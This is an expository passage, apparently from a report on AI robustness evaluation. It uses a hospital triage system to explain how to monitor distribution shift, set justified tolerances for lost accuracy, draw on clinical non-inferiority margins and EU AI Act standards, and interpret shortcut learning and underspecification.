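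Monitoring reverses the burden of proof. Before deployment, the hospital has to show that the loss is within the tolerance, whereas the monitor raises an alarm only after the data have shown that the loss exceeds it. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the loss is acceptable. Uncertainty about the source risk makes an alarm even less likely. With 200 errors in 2,000 test cases, U_S is about 11.3%, compared with an observed error rate of 10%. An alarm then requires a current error rate demonstrably above 16.3%, so a real loss of 6 points would probably never trigger one.

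The method can also be slow to raise an alarm because, to allow for gradual change, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since monitoring began. If the hospital's system had an error rate of 10% for its first 9,000 patients and 20% from then on, the average would take another 9,000 patients to reach 15%. Starting a new test at regular intervals, such as every day, and responding to the first alarm from any of them reduces this delay, but it weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm limit of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1 ÷ δ intervals, which is 1,000 days for a new test each day and a limit of 0.1%.

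The cases also have to be independent. Twenty similar patients from one outbreak provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a paper on forecasting models that adapt while in use, warns that the monitored scores can depend on one another and that adaptation can strengthen this dependence.

### When labels are scarce

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needs the right answer for each monitored case, which may arrive months later or not at all. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead use a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. These predictions are poor, so they are used only to separate likely large errors from the rest. The researchers use old labelled data to choose a threshold above which at most a fifth of cases are wrongly marked as large errors.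 In use, they track the share of cases above the threshold and raise an alarm if it grows too much.

The limit on false alarms holds if cases that the second model marks but the first model handles well make up no larger a share of all cases than in the old data. If a hospital starts to receive patients who look difficult but whom the system judges correctly, this share rises and the monitor may raise a false alarm. The monitor can also miss a concept shift. If patients who look similar to earlier ones now have different outcomes, the first model may make more errors while the second model, which receives only the inputs, marks no more cases than before.

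In experiments with artificial shifts and a tolerance of zero, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the second model's predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The researchers also trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from each US state and applied them to other states and years. In this test, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms, while the direct approach detected 1%. Missing about half of the harmful shifts is a serious drawback of working without labels.

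A few labels help a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most cases and use a small number of true labels to correct its mistakes. In the simplest version,

estimated error rate = rate by the model's labels on unlabelled cases + (true rate − rate by the model's labels) on labelled cases

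Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 12% of the hospital's unlabelled cases. In the labelled cases, it finds errors in 14%, but the true rate is 18%. The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too low there, so the estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge makes it noisier. The full method therefore gives the judge less weight when its verdicts have agreed poorly with the true labels.

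Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee against false alarms "assumption-free" because it makes no assumptions about the judge. It does require some true labels in every round, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution.

In their experiments, each round had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. As the researchers added increasing noise to images, a classifier's error rate crossed the limit in round 600. The new method raised an alarm at about round 760, and the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas did so at about round 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. In another experiment, a language model answered increasingly hard questions from round 200 on and crossed the limit in round 280. The new method and the Podkopaev and Ramdas test raised alarms at about rounds 500 and 530. With a better judge, GPT-4.1, the new method needed about 450 rounds.

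These gains are useful but modest. In the image experiment, the classifier still processed about 2,500 images after crossing the limit before the alarm went off, even though the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that allowed only a 5% chance would wait longer for the alarm.

The labelled cases would also have to be chosen at random. Clinicians naturally review the patients the system flags, so they find its false alarms but not the urgent patients it misses. If only flagged patients receive labels, the system could miss more and more urgent cases while its measured error rate stayed the same.

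## Choosing the tolerance

The hospital has accepted a loss of 5 points without giving a reason. A tolerance of 2 or 10 points would have changed many of its verdicts, so it needs to justify the number. It also needs to choose how to limit lost performance, because there is more than one way to do so.

### Three forms of threshold

The hospital can limit the drop in percentage points, as it has done so far, or the relative drop, which is the share of clean performance that the system loses. Or it can set a floor, the lowest accuracy it will accept from the system under a perturbation, whatever its clean accuracy.

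For a system that is right on 90% of clean cases, a maximum accuracy loss of 5 points, a maximum relative loss of 5.6% and a minimum accuracy of 85% are the same rule. For other systems, these rules can give different results.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the perturbation | Drop of at most 5 points | Relative drop of at most 5.6% | Floor of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 90% | 86% | Pass (4.0) | Pass (4.4%) | Pass |
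| A stronger one | 98% | 91% | Fail (7.0) | Fail (7.1%) | Pass |
| A weaker one | 80% | 75.2% | Pass (4.8) | Fail (6.0%) | Fail |

The stronger system fails two of the three tests, even though it makes fewer errors under the perturbation than either of the others. A hospital that looked only at the drop in performance would reject the best system. It would also give suppliers a perverse way to pass, because a system that does worse on clean records has less performance to lose.

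A floor has the opposite weakness because it ignores the size of the drop. The stronger system's error rate rises from 2% to 9%, and clinicians who have learned to trust it at 98% accuracy may not notice. It therefore makes sense to use both a floor and a limit on the drop in points. A limit on the relative drop adds little when the measure is accuracy, but it is more useful for measures without a natural scale, such as an agent's reward.

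A floor also prevents a slow decline. Suppose that the hospital accepts each new version of its system if it is at most 5 points less accurate than the last one. Versions that are right on 90%, 86%, 82% and 78% of cases would all be acceptable, but a floor of 85% would stop the third. (Researchers who run drug trials know the same problem as "biocreep".)

### The cost of extra errors

The most direct way to justify ε is to work out how many extra errors the hospital can cope with. Suppose that it makes 100,000 decisions a year with the system, and that 15,000 of them fall in periods when the link to the laboratory is faulty. Nurses recheck decisions in those periods and have time to catch 750 more errors than they would if the link worked. Then

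ε = 750 ÷ 15,000 = 5 points

A system that loses 4 points makes 600 extra errors, which the nurses can handle. But if the hospital measured that loss on only 2,000 cases, the upper bound on the loss could be 5.1 points, as it was for duplicated letters. A loss that large would mean 765 extra errors, slightly more than the nurses can catch.

The loss and the tolerance have to refer to the same decisions. The 600 errors are a loss of only 0.6 points when spread over all 100,000 decisions. A supplier who compared that figure with a tolerance of 5 points would make the system look far safer than it is.

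The tolerance also depends on when the nurses can do the extra work. If they can catch about two extra errors a day throughout the year, the total is still about 750, but only about 15% of the year falls in the faulty periods. They would catch about 112 errors in those periods, so ε would be 0.75 points. A tolerance of 5 points is right only if the hospital can call in extra staff when the link fails.

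The tolerance ε also depends on how often the link fails. If faulty periods covered 30,000 decisions a year, ε would fall to 2.5 points. The tolerance would not rise if the hospital found that even the best possible system loses 6 points without laboratory results, because the nurses still couldn't catch more errors. In that case, the hospital would need a better link or more nurses.

### Missed patients and false alarms

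So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that a missed patient costs ten times as much as a false alarm, because nurses have to search the unflagged records to find one and the patient gets worse in the meantime. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed patient 10, and let the hospital's budget be 750 units. If a share m of the extra errors are missed patients, an average error costs 1 + 9m units, so

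ε = 5 ÷ (1 + 9m) points

| Share of extra errors that are missed patients | Tolerance (points) | Cost of a 4-point loss, or 600 errors (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 600 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1,140 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2,220 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 3,300 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 6,000 |

A 4-point loss of accuracy is now acceptable only if at most 16 of the 600 extra errors are missed patients. Even a system that loses no accuracy can exceed the budget, since 100 more missed patients and 100 fewer false alarms leave accuracy unchanged but raise the cost by 900 units.

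The hospital should therefore set a separate tolerance for each type of error. If 30% of patients are urgent, the faulty periods contain 4,500 urgent patients and 10,500 others. The budget would allow 45 extra missed patients and 300 extra false alarms, since 45 × 10 + 300 = 750. The share of urgent patients flagged could then fall by 1 percentage point, and the share of other patients flagged could rise by 2.9 percentage points.

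The application determines which error needs the stricter limit. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. It is better for the filter to exclude some harmless videos than to show a harmful one, whereas a shop may accept false alerts if the system catches most thieves.

A robustness guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, describes a system that sorts genuine reports from false ones. The guide treats rejecting a genuine report as the especially serious error. To test the system, the provider takes equal numbers of genuine and false reports and randomly changes 5% of the words. Equal numbers are good for measuring both types of error, but a single total would give them equal weight, even though the guide treats one as more serious.

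### Groups and perturbations

The tolerance may also have to differ between groups of patients. Suppose 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients are urgent cases, and a perturbation lowers the share of urgent cases the system flags by 5 percentage points in each group. The system will miss 20 more urgent cases per 1,000 older patients and 5 more per 1,000 younger patients.

The same limit on the share of urgent patients missed in each group is a better default than the same limit on extra missed patients per 1,000, because patients presumably care about their own chance of being missed. With a limit of 5 extra missed patients per 1,000 in each group, the flagged share could fall by 1.25 points among older urgent patients and by 5 points among younger ones, so younger urgent patients would face four times as much added risk. There are good reasons to depart from this default, though.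 For example, if nurses catch fewer errors among patients who don't speak the local language, the limit for those patients should be stricter.

Perturbations differ mainly in how many decisions they affect. Let N(p) be the number of decisions a year made under perturbation p. The hospital stays within its budget of B extra errors if

the sum of N(p) × Δ(p) over all perturbations ≤ B

Suppose the hospital can cope with 1,000 extra errors a year in total and divides them among three faults.

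| Fault | Decisions affected per year | Extra errors allowed | Tolerance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty laboratory link | 15,000 | 750 | 5 |
| Duplicated letters | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Glucose in the wrong unit | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The last tolerance is far too high. A system that lost 50 points would be right on 40% of those patients, while giving everybody the same answer would be right on 70%. The fault is too rare to use up the nurses' time, but each patient it affects would be better off without the system. A calculation of total cost doesn't show this harm, so rare faults need a separate limit.

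### What would happen without the system

That limit depends on the alternative to the system, which may be a person, an older system or no system. Suppose that clinicians working alone are right on 88% of complete records and on 83% of records without laboratory results. The hospital's system falls from 90% to 86% when the results are missing. The right comparison is with the clinicians' 83%, because they wouldn't have the results either. The hospital should therefore keep the system running as long as its accuracy falls by less than 7 points from 90%.

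The alternative may be much better for glucose values in the wrong unit. If clinicians usually notice the mistake and are right on 87% of these records, the system can lose only 3 points before it does worse than they would.

A hospital that uses this method should measure the alternative under realistic pressure, because clinicians who have to take over thousands of extra decisions during a network failure may do worse than they would in a quiet trial. It should also choose the best alternative it could really use, because a weak one would allow a loss that no hospital would call robust. For example, a system that is right on 90% of clean cases could lose 20 points before it did no better than giving everybody the same answer.

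Switching to the alternative also works only if somebody notices the fault. If a laboratory changes its units without telling anyone, the system keeps making decisions and nobody takes over. Beating the alternative is therefore a minimum requirement, and the consequences of errors may require a stricter limit.

### Margins from clinical trials

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a non-inferiority trial needs a margin for how much worse a new drug may be than an established one. The US FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) derives the margin in two steps. The first margin, M1, is the whole benefit that the established drug is expected to have over a placebo. A new drug that falls short of the established one by that much may not work at all. The second, M2, is the largest part of that benefit that doctors consider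 acceptable to lose.

For the hospital, giving everyone the same answer can serve as the placebo. That answer is right in 70% of cases and the system is right in 90%, so the system's benefit, M1, is 20 points. A tolerance ε of 5 points preserves three quarters of that benefit. If the hospital required only half to be preserved, ε would be 10 points.

The first step is easier for the hospital than for a drug company, because the hospital can calculate the accuracy of a constant answer on its own test cases. Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so the drug company has to take M1 from older trials, whose patients may have been different.

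The second step is more controversial. EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, proposed in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that meeting M1 should be enough to show a drug is effective. This would avoid an "uncomfortable" and subjective decision about how much of the benefit to preserve. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies also complained that the draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the FDA did not redefine it in the final version.

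EFSPI has a point if the only question is whether a drug works, but the hospital already knows that its system beats a constant answer. It wants to know how much of that advantage it can accept losing. M1 alone would allow a loss of nearly all of it.

The European regulator also gives no formula. EMA's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires both clinical and statistical reasons for the margin and warns that no rule covers every clinical situation. It also requires the whole confidence interval, not just the measured difference, to lie on the right side of the margin. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation ended on 31 May 2026, is meant to replace the current guideline.

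Regulators did use fixed margins for antibiotics. From the 1990s, most antibiotic trials submitted to the FDA used a margin of 15 percentage points if the better drug cured 80% to 89% of patients, and 20 points if it cured 70% to 79%. In 1997 European regulators proposed a margin of 10 points, or less for drugs that cure more than 90%. A trial showing that a new drug was at most 12 points worse than the old one, with both curing about 75% of patients, would have passed under the American rule and failed under the European one.

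The wider American margin is hard to defend on medical grounds, because a lower cure rate doesn't make a missed cure less harmful. The wider margin did allow much smaller trials. For two equally good drugs that cure 75% of patients, a trial with the usual 80% chance of success needs about 290 patients per group with a 10-point margin and about 74 with a 20-point margin. The FDA later abandoned these steps. A hospital would repeat the mistake of widening the margin if it raised its tolerance because it had few test cases.

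Patients may accept a slightly less effective drug because it is cheaper, has fewer side effects or requires a shorter treatment, but a faulty laboratory link brings no such advantage. The benefit of using the system at all, including the time it saves clinicians, is what can justify the lost performance, and the hospital should name that benefit when it sets ε.

### Ordinary variation

A supplier might instead argue that a loss is acceptable if it is no larger than the differences in performance people already accept. Suppose the system's accuracy on clean records ranges from 87% to 92% across ten hospitals. The supplier could argue that a loss of 5 points is acceptable because nobody has withdrawn the system from the hospital where its accuracy is 87%.

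One reason is that the loss adds to the existing variation between hospitals. A 5-point loss would take the hospital with 87% accuracy down to 82%, which is below the accepted range. The range also doesn't prove that anyone considered 87% acceptable, since the weakest hospital may not know how it compares with the others.

Setting ε equal to the gap between an agent's best and worst runs would also give unstable systems a larger tolerance. Of the programming agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the least consistent would get almost three times the tolerance of the most consistent.

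Variation limits how strict a test can be in practice. With 2,000 cases, of which 9% change in one direction or the other, the upper bound on the loss is about 1.1 points above the measured loss. Even a system with a measured loss of zero would fail to show that it meets a tolerance of 1 point. If the hospital has good reasons for such a strict tolerance, it should keep the tolerance and use more cases or repeated runs.

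### When nobody knows how often attacks happen

The cost calculation needs the number of affected decisions. The hospital can find that number in the logs for a faulty link, but it can't look up how many clinics will adjust their referral letters to get patients seen sooner.

Suppose a search for damaging wordings lowers the system's accuracy by 12 points on the letters it alters, and that the hospital can cope with 240 extra errors a year from this source. If every one of its 100,000 letters were manipulated, ε would be 0.24 points, which hardly any system could meet. But the hospital can turn the calculation round and ask how common manipulation would have to be before the system broke the budget:

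240 ÷ (100,000 × 0.12) = 2% of letters

The remaining question is whether the share of manipulated letters is above or below 2%. Clinicians could check a random sample of 300 letters against the patients' later records. If they found no manipulation, the share would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming they can recognise a manipulated letter. They would have to repeat the check, because clinics may copy a trick once they hear it works.

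Another approach is to set the tolerance so that attacks aren't worth the attacker's time. If it takes a clinic five minutes to tune a letter, and an urgent appointment saves it an hour of phone calls, tuning saves time overall once more than one attempt in twelve succeeds. The hospital could therefore require a success rate below 8%. This limit doesn't depend on how common attacks are now. The approach fails for spam, because an attempt costs almost nothing and even a tiny success rate is profitable. Limiting how often a sender can try is more useful in that case.

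### What the law requires

European law doesn't set a numerical tolerance for the hospital. The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in health care, hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness.

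The two phrases imply different standards. An "appropriate level" suggests a tolerance for some loss. "As resilient as possible", taken literally, would rule out every avoidable loss, even a tenth of a point that costs millions to remove. The article doesn't explain how to reconcile them. Under it, providers must declare levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

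Article 15 doesn't apply yet. Its requirements were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients
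- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices

Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### What the standards add

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. They are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into checkable requirements. The European Commission explains that a system that meets an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the authorities have to prove otherwise. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports in its October 2026 update that only one such standard, on quality management, had been published.

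The standard on robustness is at an early stage. It used to share Part 2 of a draft called prEN 18229 with accuracy, and the comment period for that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. The series now has a different order:

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Logging |
| 2 | Transparency |
| 3 | Human oversight |
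| 4 | Accuracy |
| 5 | Robustness |

The first three parts appear in a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and the fourth in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards body has an entry for the fifth, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project and lists no draft. (The old numbering still causes confusion. DIN lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", followed by a summary about transparency.)

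The European standards bodies have tried to speed up the development of standards. An exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), lets a standard skip the final formal vote if the consultation on its draft goes well. For robustness, a new draft has to be written before that consultation can take place.

A separate draft standard, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry lists adversarial examples among the draft's subjects, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* says the draft went out for consultation on 7 May 2026. The hospital may therefore have to follow one standard for faulty laboratory links and another for manipulated letters.

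The most detailed procedure so far is in ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft standard on neural networks with nearly the same pass rule as the hospital's. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC has not yet published it as a standard. The draft lets the organisation choose its own threshold, but the organisation must set it before the assessment and justify it in writing from the task, the context and existing good practice. Testers must judge each part of the domain against its own threshold and examine meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones. Regular checks once the system is in use apply the same thresholds.

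The draft's one serious gap is that its pass rule uses the *measured* drop, with no allowance for chance. The hospital's system would therefore pass on duplicated letters, although the paired test left that result undecided. A supplier could also benefit from testing fewer cases, because small samples more often show a misleadingly small drop. The EMA's rule about the whole confidence interval would close this gap.

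Spain's AESIA guide isn't binding and is meant to help companies until the European standards arrive. It also leaves the thresholds to the provider, who has to document them and tell users if the system can no longer meet them. But its example of a system for promoting employees is looser than the ISO/IEC draft, because it allows developers to settle on some threshold values during development and to repeat the process until the system is robust enough. If they keep using the same test cases, they may tune the system to those cases or choose a threshold because the system already meets it.

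Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can solve the problem, because even similar uses need different tests. They compare two systems that look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against deliberate attacks. They trained the tuberculosis system on X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States.

They propose general standards that would define the terms and principles, and standards for each field that would list the likely perturbations, with their causes and remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a public repository of tests, metrics and thresholds, to which providers could contribute their experience. Regulators' test environments, known as sandboxes, would supplement the benchmarks.

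The repository would help a hospital that now has to invent its own suite, but it wouldn't by itself produce a good ε. If providers contribute most of the thresholds, these may just be limits that existing systems can meet, and later providers may copy them as good practice. An entry that recorded how many decisions a fault affects, how much harm the errors cause and how well people do without the system would be harder to misuse, because another hospital could substitute its own figures.

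### Is every tolerance arbitrary?

All of these methods require judgement, and critics of non-inferiority trials conclude that the margin is "essentially arbitrary", a charge Phillips sets out in slides for the Society for Clinical Trials. People weigh risks and benefits differently, and in practice the margin is the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. Patients, meanwhile, want better treatments, not slightly worse ones. The history of antibiotic margins partly supports the charge.

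A common reply is that a judgement can be good or bad without being a calculation. *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a teaching text, calls the margin a clinical and ethical judgement that the designers must be able to defend before the trial begins. That is true, but it wouldn't persuade a critic who thinks people can defend almost any number.

The hospital example gives a better answer. Anyone who wants to change the hospital's tolerance of 5 points has to explain who will catch another 750 errors if it rises to 10, or why nurses who can catch 750 errors should have to deal with only 150 if it falls to 1. They may have an answer, for instance that the estimate of the nurses' time is wrong, and the hospital can check such claims.

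The hospital also cannot avoid the problem by not setting a tolerance. If it keeps using a system that loses 4 points, it has accepted that loss, whether or not it wrote down a limit. A rule of "no significant drop" also contains an implicit tolerance, which is more arbitrary than 5 points because it depends on how many cases the tester happened to use.

The exact tolerance often doesn't affect the verdict. For the faulty laboratory link, the nurses' capacity gave a tolerance of 5 points (if nearly all the extra errors are false alarms), the comparison with clinicians gave 7, and preserving half of the system's benefit gave 10. Under all three methods, a system passes if it clearly loses less than 5 points and fails if it clearly loses more than 10. The verdict depends on the choice of method only when the loss is between 5 and 10 points, and the hospital can report that it does.

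The critics are right that no test can prove a missed patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If one extra error in ten is a missed patient, raising that ratio from 10 to 30 halves the tolerance, from 2.6 points to 1.3. The supplier gains from a low ratio and patients bear the consequences, so patients and clinicians should have the main say in setting it, and they should settle it before anyone has seen the results.

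## What a loss of performance shows about how a system generalises

Suppose that referral letters start to arrive with an extra line at the top, naming the software that the clinic used. The hospital adds such a line to its 2,000 test records, and the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. It is tempting to conclude that the system never learned what makes a case urgent. That conclusion rests on three premises:

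1. The perturbation leaves the right decisions unchanged and the information needed to reach them intact.
2. A system that relies on what determines the right decision would hardly have changed.
3. Performance fell by more than chance explains.

If all of them are true, the system relies at least partly on something else, and its results in the clean condition reflect brittle generalisation. But any of them can be false, in which case a large loss has another explanation.

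### Where the inference breaks down

In the example, the letter may still contain the information, but the system may not read it. Many systems read only a fixed amount of text. If the extra line pushes the end of each letter past that limit, the system misses the last sentence, which is often where a doctor explains the worry. The hospital can check this by shortening another part of the letter to make room for the line. If accuracy returns to 90%, the drop came from the missing text rather than from the content of the added line.

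Some perturbations also mislead people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. One alteration cut the photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, and people then kept only 76% of their normal accuracy. If a network also kept 76%, that would be poor evidence of brittleness, because the shuffling may have destroyed information that anybody would need. (It may also have made the task slower rather than impossible. With a minute per picture, people would probably do better.)

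The second premise also fails, because a system can lose performance by relying on something that determines the right decision. Suppose the laboratory switches its glucose unit from mg/dL to mmol/L and writes the new unit beside every value, so no information is lost. A system that ignores glucose loses no performance. A system that has correctly learned that very high glucose is urgent, but reads only the number, now misses those patients because 500 mg/dL is recorded as 28 mmol/L. Converting the unit would restore its performance, but retraining it to depend less on glucose would make it worse.

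Refusals cause a similar problem. Most of Claude 4.6 Opus's large loss on scrambled mathematics problems came from declining to answer, which reveals little about how it solves the problems it does answer.

Chance can produce a large loss of accuracy if the tester selects cases by their results. Suppose an agent solves each task on 80% of attempts, at random. A tester runs it once, keeps only the tasks it solved, rewords them and runs it again. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, even though the rewording had no effect. A second run of the unaltered tasks would show the same fall.

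Even when all the premises hold, a loss of performance shows only that the system relies on "something else". To find out what that is, the tester has to change one suspected feature at a time.

### Shortcuts

When a system loses performance under distribution shift, the suspected cause is usually a shortcut. The best-known account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Robert Geirhos and colleagues, 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use.

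In one simple example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures made the same way. When the shapes swap positions, it misclassifies them, because it has learned where the shapes appear rather than what they look like.

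This network generalised very well to every picture that follows the rule about position, so it would be misleading to say that it failed to generalise. A rule about shape would fit the training pictures just as well, and also test pictures from the same source, so no amount of clean test data could show which rule the network had learned. The loss of performance shows that it learned the rule about position.

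The effect can be large. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported on a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The network could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, partly from metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

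The study measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients only by the source of their X-ray would have achieved 0.86. The network achieved 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital. A tester could have looked for the shortcut directly by covering the markers, or by pasting one hospital's marker onto the other's X-rays.

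Every learned rule uses correlations, and doctors use shortcuts too. A doctor who knows that a patient comes from intensive care expects to find something serious, and is usually right. A shortcut does harm only where the correlation breaks, so a rule based on the ward may be acceptable in a hospital that never reorganises its wards. But a hospital that relies on such a rule should state in the domain of its robustness claim that the wards must stay as they are, and it should not expect the system to work elsewhere.

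Geirhos and colleagues also warn against giving a system too much credit. A system that relies on a shortcut can appear to have an ability it lacks until somebody removes the shortcut. In their example from psychology, researchers thought that rats were finding their way through a maze by telling colours apart, until they discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

### Equal on clean data, different under stress

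Sometimes several rules fit the training data, and the one the system learns depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on clean test data but behave differently in use.

They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let N be the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. Let β be the number of people one infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days an infection lasts. Then

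daily change in I = β × I × S ÷ N − I ÷ D

At the start nearly everybody can catch the disease, so S ÷ N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1 ÷ D. The early data therefore lets us estimate only this difference. The rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.2 and D is 10, so both versions fit the early weeks equally well and more data from those weeks would not help anybody choose between them. They diverge later, when fewer people are left to infect. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 15% in the second. (The peak share is 1 − (1 + ln R) ÷ R, where R = β × D, which is 1.5 in the first version and 2 in the second.)

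D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On clean ImageNet pictures, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most strongly pixelated pictures from ImageNet-C, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 would typically differ by about half a point on clean pictures and 11 points on pixelated ones. Choosing a copy by its clean accuracy would therefore be much like choosing one at random.

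The copies diverged less on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. All 50 did badly, with an average accuracy of 25.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Variation between copies shows what the training data did not determine, so a loss that they all share needs another explanation.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks performed similarly on images from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied much more on images from a camera type they had not been trained on.

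A robustness result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the supplier retrains the system on the same data, its clean accuracy may stay at 90% while the accuracy it loses on duplicated letters doubles, so the hospital has to run the suite again. Because of underspecification, the supplier can also improve robustness cheaply by training ten copies and keeping the one that loses the least accuracy under perturbations, provided that it measures that copy's loss again on new cases.

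In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a materials science study that adds evidence about which rules equally accurate models learn. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* summarises the findings. When X-rays pass through a crystal, they form peaks at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. Researchers use these peaks, called Bragg reflections, to work out how much of a titanium alloy is in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta.

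The team trained two networks to do this. Both had first learned from ordinary photographs, and one had also learned from simulated X-ray patterns. Both then received the same final training on 250 patterns from real experiments, and both were highly accurate on conventional tests. But robustness tests and maps of the parts of each pattern that the networks used indicated that the network trained on simulated patterns relied on the Bragg reflections, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise instead.

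Noise can predict an alloy's composition if, for example, technicians measured similar samples on the same day with the same settings. A network that relies on that noise would fail on another instrument. Maps of this kind can mislead, so it matters that the robustness tests supported the same conclusion. The comparison also suggests extra training on simulated patterns as a remedy. These patterns contained the physics without the quirks of the laboratory's measurements, so training on them made the right rule easier to learn than the wrong one. This is a small demonstration, though, with 250 examples of one alloy.

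### Shape and texture

Researchers have long disputed which features neural networks use to recognise images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves* (2018) proposed the "texture hypothesis", that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the dominant kind of image classifier, rely more on surface texture than on overall shape. Its main test used pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a CNN, chose it about 22% of the time.

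If a picture has the shape of one object and the texture of an elephant, it has no right answer, so choosing "elephant" isn't a mistake. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that testing with such pictures shows which cue determines the answer when the two conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network's intermediate layers may contain information about shape even if texture determines the final answer.

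A tester can measure how much a network depends on a cue by removing that cue and leaving the rest. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* did this with ResNet-50. The network kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away most of the texture, and 83% when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. A finer, six-by-six shuffle, which destroys local shape, reduced accuracy the most, for people as well as for the network. These figures are evidence against a strong reliance on texture, but they depend on how strongly each cue was suppressed. A stronger filter would presumably have lowered the 80% figure.

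The size of the difference between people and networks also depends on how one counts. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks saw pictures with conflicting cues and no shading. They identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people identified the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%. The study concludes that networks are considerably more biased towards texture. But texture makes up 44% of the networks' correct answers and 39% of people's, which is not a large difference. The networks' bigger problem was that they matched neither cue in more than a third of trials. (The tests also differed, because people were told which cue to name.)

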